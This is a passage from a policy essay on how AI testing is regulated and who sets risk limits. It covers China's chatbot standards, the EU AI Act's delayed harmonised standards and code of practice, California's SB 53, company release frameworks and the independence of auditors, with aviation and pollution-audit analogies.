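The procedure still has weaknesses. The company writes its own questions, so it can raise its score by writing easy ones. Chance also affects the result. If the question bank is large, a chatbot that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will still pass the manual check about one time in six, and the 2024 document does not stop a company that fails narrowly from drawing another 1,000 questions.

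The pass marks are also less strict in law than they look. Under the 2024 document, a company that misses one has to record that it "does not conform" and explain why, but it can also argue that it has achieved the same safety by other means. The company may do the whole assessment itself, as long as its legal representative and the managers in charge sign the report. A catalogue entry lists the 2025 standard, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), as "Recommended". Its main text includes the 90% limit, but the sizes of the question banks and the limits on refusals are now in an appendix marked "for reference". Even so, both documents exist to support the filing process, and a company that ignored them would have to persuade the regulator in some other way. The American research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures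 were, since Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

China could write such a specific test partly because its government can list the content it doesn't want. It has been less specific about the dangers that worry frontier developers elsewhere. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no separate test or pass mark for any of these.

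### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are largely management-based. Coglianese and Crum point to the duty to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for as long as a system is in use. But the Act also requires accuracy and robustness, and the EU expected technical standards to explain how companies should measure them.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, to write the standards. Both are private associations of national standards bodies, and their committees consist mostly of experts from companies, universities and interest groups. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It came more than a year before the EU published the AI Act, so the committees began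 work while legislators were still changing the text.

A finished standard gains special legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. If there were a harmonised standard for measuring the accuracy of medical AI, and the maker of the scan-reading software followed it, the authorities would have to accept that the software met the Act's accuracy requirement unless they could show otherwise. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firm could use its own method, but it would then have to convince the authorities that the method was good enough. Most firms therefore have a strong reason to follow the standards. The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, so a standard on accuracy wouldn't help a firm show that doctors can properly oversee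 the software.

The committees missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated its request that June and gave them until August, a deadline they also missed. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286. The standards bodies had approved it in June and published it in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

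EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in every sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The standard is useful because a company without such procedures will probably test badly. But the maker of the scan-reading software could follow it perfectly and still not know how many scans to use. The standards that should help with that were still in development in October.

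The delay forced the EU to change the law. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Union's Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the regulation bears the date 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. (A timeline from the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which doesn't match the Official Journal.)

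The regulation postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, compliance was more of a burden than the EU had expected because the standards were late and some member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems.

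Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't make the demands any lighter. That is true, but the delay did solve a practical problem. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, pay for tests based on its guess, and perhaps repeat them once the standard appeared. However, the delay also means that job applicants have to wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection against badly tested hiring tools.

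The Commission had originally wanted the duties to start once standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The final law makes those the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan, but if the committees are late again, either the duties will start without the standards or the EU will have to postpone the duties a second time. When standards are late or inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would then need to find people who can write these rules faster than the committees have written the standards.

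### A code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the Commission had not asked for standards by October 2026. When the AI Act became law, a standards committee would have had little to write down. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that no standards existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. They warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, and proposed a group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

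The Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. The Commission's AI Office started the drafting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access. The chairs produced three drafts and then the final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

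Only the code's chapter on safety and security deals with dangerous capabilities, and it applies only to models that pose systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write its own safety framework and to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It has to evaluate the model with methods that suit each danger, such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming, or experiments that measure how much the model helps people do something harmful. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, and the company has to report the results to the AI Office.

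Unlike the Chinese standard, the code sets no number of questions and no pass rate. It describes what a good evaluation is like, in much the same terms as Paskov and colleagues had used:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is true of the model in the test, rather than a product of how the testers phrased the questions.
- **External validity** means that the result is also a good guide to what happens outside the test.
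- **Reproducibility** means that someone else who repeats the test with the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.

Paskov and colleagues give an example of a test with low external validity. Meta tested Llama 3 by measuring how often it complied with harmful requests. But anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, so the test was a poor guide to the harm the model could do in practice. A company following the code would have to account for this. The code doesn't specify how, so two companies could do it in quite different ways and both claim to comply.

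Under the AI Act, a company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard creates a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission still presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. For now the difference may not matter much, because the Commission both endorsed the code and enforces the rules, and it has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. The difference would matter more in a dispute, where a company with the presumption could insist that the Commission prove a breach, while a signatory could only offer its adherence to the code as evidence. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and demonstrate compliance by some other means.

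### California's trust in developers

California's SB 53 leaves even more to the companies, because large frontier developers choose their own tests and describe them in a published safety framework. They must explain how they check whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe, how they use outside assessors, and how they consider the results before releasing the model. They must also explain how they take account of national and international standards.

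The law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a test procedure it has published. If a developer promises to run a particular hacking test on every new frontier model and then skips it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer drops the promise, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The published documents may omit trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

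*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, makes the best argument for this approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may commit itself to rules that don't work, but if it waits for proof, people may get hurt. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

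The first half of this argument is persuasive. If California had written a hacking test into SB 53 in 2025, a frontier model would probably have made it obsolete by now. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and legislators can later turn the best practices into requirements.

The second half depends on California's ability to check the claims, which is still weak. Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require an independent audit. It can punish false statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects some employees who report dangers. Together with the incident reports, these measures could expose a company that lies or has a serious accident, but they are much less likely to expose one that honestly runs a poor test. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about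 serious incidents. They leave open how detailed the frameworks should be, which will largely determine whether there is anything definite to verify.

### Who makes the value choices

When a law leaves the test procedure to a private committee, the committee may end up making political decisions. Suppose a standard requires the scan-reading software to find 90% of tumours. The test set contains 1,000 tumours, 400 of them in women with dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. The software finds 328 of those 400, or 82%, and 576 of the other 600, or 96%. That makes 904 in total, so it passes. If the standard instead required 90% in each group, the software would fail. Choosing between the two versions means deciding whether good results for most women can make up for worse results for the rest.

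In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would write the rules that really mattered, despite having little experience with fundamental rights. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard but can't veto it. Taking part in a standards committee also takes years of meetings, which a large company can staff much more easily than a charity can.

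China's standard has the same problem to a greater degree. The organisations that drafted the 2025 version include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies helped write the test that their own chatbots must pass, and helped decide which questions about Chinese history a chatbot must answer. They know the most about how chatbots fail, but that is a better reason to consult them than to let them help draft the pass mark.

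European standards bodies sell their documents, so people who wanted to challenge a standard once had trouble even reading it. The EU's Court of Justice has gradually treated harmonised standards more like law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued its supplier over stone that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The court held that a harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, since people must be able to find out what the law requires. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 and the AI standards that follow it.

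The closest case to AI testing is about cigarettes. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, and refers to international standards for measuring them. Under those standards, a machine smokes the cigarette with the ventilation holes in its filter open. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that smokers cover many of the holes with their fingers and lips, and so inhale far more than the machine measures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) that the standards couldn't bind the general public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal, but could bind tobacco companies that had access to them. The legislature had set the limits, but the measuring procedure affected how much tar a legal cigarette could deliver.

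Defenders of the European system reply that the committees' power is limited, because the Commission decides what to ask for and checks the result before citing it, and nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. Consumers also have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Defenders also argue that members of parliament can't write test procedures for hundreds of products, and that officials who tried would have to rely on many of the same experts.

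These replies work fairly well for technical questions, such as how many scans make a reliable sample, but less well for questions of value. The Commission can reject a standard, but when the standards are already more than a year late, it will be under pressure to accept whatever it receives. One consumer group on a committee can argue for separate results for women with dense breast tissue, but it may well lose, and few people outside the committee would know the issue had been debated.

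The law can keep some of these choices away from the committees. New York's council listed the groups that a bias audit must compare, and left the formula to city officials. The Commission could similarly require in its request that medical software reach its accuracy target in every large group of patients, and let the committee work out the sample sizes. Officials won't foresee every choice, because some become visible only when engineers try to write the procedure. A committee that finds one could publish the options and ask the Commission to choose, which should take much less time than changing the law again.

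## How much risk is acceptable, and who sets the limit

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It recruits 200 volunteers with basic training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory problem of similar difficulty. Half can use the model, and the other half have only a search engine. Twenty-five of the volunteers with the model solve the problem, compared with 10 of those without it.

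The company still has to decide whether to release the model, and the same evidence can lead to either decision, depending on the company's rule. It can't release the model if its rule is to hold back any that more than doubles an amateur's chance of success. But it can if the rule is to hold back only models that most amateurs succeed with, because three-quarters of the amateurs still failed with this one.

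The stricter rule gives more weight to people who might die in an attack, while the looser one favors the company's shareholders and people who would use the model to study diseases or write software. The two groups are mostly different people, and a victim might live in a country where the company has no customers. More testing can't determine how much danger to one group is worth accepting for the benefit of another.

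In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science can't answer. Some are about values, and others are about facts that are out of practical reach. For example, Weinberg wrote that it would take about eight billion mice to find out by experiment whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent. Deciding whether to release an AI model involves both kinds of question. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is tolerable is a question about values, and testers can't release the model thousands of times to check that the chance is one in a thousand.

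*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, argues that people accept options, which come with risks and benefits, rather than risks by themselves. A commuter may accept the danger of driving to work until a safer train line opens. The company in the example could also release its model only to vetted laboratories, or spend three months improving its filters. If the three months would remove most of the danger, an immediate release is hard to defend even when the risk is small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices change how large the risks are.

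### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Both the company's possible rules are capability thresholds, levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example: a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

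To compare the trial with a risk threshold, someone has to estimate how many people want to make a biological weapon. Suppose ten amateurs seriously try each year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model. If the model multiplies that chance by two and a half, as in the trial, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 1% to about 2.5%. That increase exceeds a limit of one percentage point. If only one person is trying, the increase is 0.15 points, well within the limit, but with 100 people it is nearly 13 points.

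Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they limit what society actually cares about, but that the estimates are too unreliable to decide releases. They recommend using the two kinds of threshold together:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Trace the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
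3. Use that level as the capability threshold, and rely mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model.

The risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not fully determine it, because a company might have good reasons to distrust a risk estimate, or the capability might have large benefits. The main advantage of starting with risk is consistency. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately could tolerate many more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing.

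Koessler and colleagues concede that these risks are hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists. A company that wants to release a model can also choose assumptions that make it look safe and present the result as science. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single person can easily adjust the total. This should help, but much depends on who picks the assessors.

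How much risk a model adds also depends on what it is compared with. If other companies' models already give similar help, a new one adds little risk. But if each company also counts the models it expects its rivals to release, they can all cite one another to justify being reckless.

### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in some older industries publish numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples, among others:

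| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| American airliners (1988 guidance) | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants (2020) | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear plants (2020) | An accident that kills 10 people: 1 in 100,000 per year; 100 people: 1 in 10 million; 1,000 people: 1 in a billion |

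These limits are hard to compare because they use different units. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, the aviation limit allows one such failure per century. The British rule has a middle zone, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, where the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the Dutch formula, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely, so the Dutch chose to be especially cautious about large disasters. Anyone setting a limit for AI would also have to decide whether to be especially cautious about them.

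These numbers are less scientific than they look. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Still, a published number lets people see what the regulator has decided and argue about it.

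Copying one of these limits for AI would achieve little at present. If a law set a limit of one in a billion for frontier models, nobody could tell whether a model met it. Aircraft engineers can run a part until it breaks and use the failure rates to calculate the risk to the whole plane. AI developers have no comparable data on attackers, who also change their methods when a safeguard stops them. The time period is also difficult to choose. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

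### Who can stop a release

In late 2026, AI companies set most of the risk limits for their own frontier models, including those in the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

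The companies mostly use words where an aviation regulator would use a number. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with limited training (for example, an undergraduate science degree) make and use biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the invented trial, the model helped 15 more people in every 100 succeed, and someone at the company would have to decide whether that is significant or meaningful. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describe risks as "low" or "very unlikely".

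The two companies give the power to decide to different people:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | A Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appoints |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
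| When the board comes in | It must approve the risk report, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other companies' models | It can reverse a decision |
| Who can change the limits | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides; the board can reverse the decision |

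The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. OpenAI's advisory group is weaker because management can overrule it or decide without it, and the framework expressly denies it the power to "filibuster".

The most important difference is in the last row. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the chief executive could receive a worrying test result, loosen the limit and approve the release, unless the board stepped in. At Anthropic, the chief executive would need the board's approval to change the limit. That is a modest safeguard, since the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

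Both companies have changed their limits. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report, according to the company's online change log (Anthropic 2026). Others made it looser, such as one in May 2025 that excluded more kinds of untrustworthy insider from the threats the security standard had to cover.

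The largest change to Anthropic's policy came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

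OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The exception also weakens one of the framework's better features, the fixed comparison with the tools of 2021, which otherwise prevents a company from using its rivals' releases as an excuse.

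In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming system called Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not yet written the standard for them. The company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

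These pauses are good evidence that company leaders sometimes say no, but weaker evidence that anyone else could order a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) argues that real control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and who are accountable if they don't. It calls for every AI company to say publicly who has that power, how long they have had it, how often decisions have changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop.

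By that standard, both frameworks are incomplete. They identify the office that decides, but neither reports how many decisions changed after someone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues also found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Three of these researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject. Their finding fairly describes what the companies have published, but it understates what the law allows. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model in the EU.

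### Should a public body set the limit?

The argument for public authority has three premises and a conclusion:

- A limit on risk is a value judgement.
- People who bear a risk should have a say in how large it can be.
- AI developers gain from lax limits.
- Therefore, public bodies should set the limits.

Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, because a company doesn't bear most of the harm its model could do to outsiders. Even Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

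**Limits as value judgements.** A useful limit also requires a lot of technical knowledge, which regulators mostly lack, and this is the strongest objection to letting them set it. An official who has never run a biology evaluation could easily set a threshold that last year's models already exceed, or one so high that models become dangerous before they reach it. This is a good reason for officials not to write capability thresholds on their own, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide how many deaths are tolerable, because knowing how a model works doesn't make someone better at that decision. Companies also lack some of the relevant knowledge. In the invented example, the most important figure was the number of people trying to make a weapon, which an intelligence agency is much more likely to estimate well than an AI company is.

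A public body that sets the limit might not give the people at risk a say. The industry may capture politicians, or politicians may use the limit to punish a company they dislike. An American regulator also doesn't answer to people in Kenya or Brazil, who could die in the same epidemic. Aviation already had its one-in-a-billion limit when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. The best argument for a public body is that the public has more power over a government than over a company's board. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review its decisions. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would require a judge's approval before the government blocks a model. Requiring the body to take public comments and publish its reasons would make capture harder, but wouldn't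 do much for people abroad.

Developers would also suffer from a disaster. A company whose model helped cause an epidemic would probably not survive the lawsuits, and its staff could catch the disease. Anthropic's pause shows that a company may give up revenue to be cautious. But a company can't lose more than it has, and a catastrophe could do many times that much damage, so even a selfish and perfectly rational company would take more risk than the public should want. Competition makes this worse. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their policies to account for less careful rivals, which suggests that good intentions aren't enough to keep a limit in place.

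Someone who accepts all three premises could still think it is too early for public limits, since tests go out of date faster than legislatures change statutes. Koessler and colleagues reply that a risk threshold stays useful for longer, because it limits the harm and lets companies find new ways to stay below it. But regulators would have to check the companies' risk estimates, and might need to make their own, and nobody yet knows how to make good ones.

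I think the argument holds for the value judgement but not, for now, for the detailed thresholds. A public body could state roughly how much risk is acceptable, have companies propose capability thresholds to match, and review both every year. It could also require companies to get its approval before loosening a threshold once they have seen a model's results. Officials wouldn't need to know the right threshold in advance, and the rule would address the most obvious weakness in letting companies set their own.

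## Who runs the tests and who judges the results

A risk limit restrains a company only if someone measures the model properly and is willing to report a bad result. The tester needs access to the model, which the developer controls, and often needs the developer's money too. Much of the argument about who should run the tests is about how far a tester can displease the developer without losing that access or funding.

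Running a test and judging the result are separate jobs. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a company's model by agreement, government staff run the test and the company decides what to do about the result. For medical software in the EU, usually the manufacturer runs the tests and an outside assessor decides whether they are good enough.

### Four arrangements

| Who tests | Who pays | Access to the model | Who can sue or dismiss the tester |
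|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Complete | Managers can dismiss the staff who test. Regulators and injured customers can pursue the company. |
| A private assessor hired by the developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows, unless a law requires more | The developer can hire someone else next year, or sue for breach of contract. Injured outsiders have a harder case. |
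| An assessor appointed by the state | Taxpayers, or the developer through a fixed fee | Whatever the law or the appointment provides | The state can stop appointing the assessor. |
| A government institute | Mostly taxpayers | By agreement, unless a statute compels it | Ministers or officials can replace its head. Lawsuits are difficult, because American law, for example, bars most negligence claims over officials' discretionary judgements. |

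The developer's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training, without sending its weights to anyone. But they work for the people who want to release it. A hired outside assessor doesn't report to the company's managers, but the company is still its client. New York City's bias audits work this way, as will the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

State appointment is rarer in AI. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and fine a provider that refuses them access. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would fall somewhere in between. Licensing excludes incompetent assessors, but licensed assessors still want repeat business from the developers they assess.

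### Conformity assessment, step by step

The AI Act uses several of these arrangements for high-risk systems, and the first step is to work out which one applies.

For seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including employment, the provider assesses its own compliance. The maker of the hiring tool checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then compares its technical documentation, including the test results, with the rules on matters such as data and accuracy. It must also confirm that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. If the system passes these checks, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. Nobody outside the company has to look at the tests before the tool goes on sale, although the authorities can ask for the documents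 later.

Biometrics, such as face recognition, is the exception. A provider can assess its own system only if it has followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The only harmonised standard by October 2026 was the one on quality management, which doesn't cover those requirements, so a company preparing a biometric system had no way to qualify for self-assessment. (If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor does the notified body's job.)

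Products with their own safety laws follow the procedure in those laws. The scan-reading software needs a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds to what that body can inspect:

1. The firm chooses a notified body, applies to it and pays its fees.
2. The body examines the firm's quality management system.
3. It reads the technical documentation. Where relevant, it can have full access to the data the firm used to train and test the software.
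4. If the firm's tests don't satisfy it, the body can ask for more evidence, and it has to run adequate tests of its own if they still fall short.
5. If all other reasonable methods fail, it can request access to the model itself, including the weights.
6. If the software passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment.

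The assessor mostly inspects documents and runs its own tests only when something looks wrong. This saves a lot of work, but a firm whose documents look careful may never face an independent test.

If a product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, adding a high-risk AI system to the product doesn't remove that option, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments. The Commission will itself assess some of the AI systems that it supervises and that need outside assessment.

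The supply of notified bodies is a bigger problem, because member states were slow to set up the system for approving them. The amendments let a body apply once for approval under both a product law and the AI Act. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, they also let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions. About 50 bodies were approved under the Medical Device Regulation by 2025, so the maker of the scan-reading software should be able to find one. But the 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin in August. A firm that leaves its assessment until those six months will need a body approved under the AI Act itself.

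Notified bodies also have a mixed record. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. A patient sued TÜV, and in *Schmitt* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. Whether patients could get damages depended on national law.

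The EU requires unannounced visits to medical-device makers at least once every five years. These visits should help with fraud in a factory, but they are less useful for software, because an inspector who arrives without warning will find the same files as one who gave notice. For AI, the equivalent of a surprise visit would be a test set that the firm has never seen.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

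In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in heavily polluting industries had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. The first group went on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later returned to some factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors assigned to the second group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

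Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny pieces of soot and dust). When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

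This evidence is unusually good because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central fund and how much from the threat of a second measurement.

Firms that evaluate frontier AI models have even more reason than factory auditors in Gujarat to keep each client happy. An auditor who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, but a firm that evaluates frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients.

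Gujarat's remedy is harder to copy for AI models. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. But two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one of them is better at eliciting its abilities. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and very few organisations can run a serious test for biological weapons risks. A repeat check looks more practical for now. A public body could pay a second team to rerun, say, a tenth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model, and then investigate any large differences. For hiring tools, where the audit is mostly arithmetic, a city could copy nearly the whole Gujarat system.

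### What Boeing's engineers did for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency can't check every part itself, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. They act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pointing too steeply upwards. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and both flights ended in fatal crashes.

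*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation report, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

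With the MAX, the company had important information, the people working on the regulator's behalf depended on the company for their careers, and the regulator didn't know enough to ask the right question. These failures don't show that delegation in general causes crashes. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer, and one aircraft program can't show how often delegated engineers find a fault that the regulator would have missed.

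AI companies' own evaluators are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that no American government agency certifies frontier models. California receives summaries of what the companies find, but state officials would need considerable expertise to notice that a summary had left out the most worrying test. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who does work on its behalf, and by penalising managers who interfere with them. A law on AI testing could include similar protections at little cost, even if it left the testing to the developers.

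### When governments do their own testing

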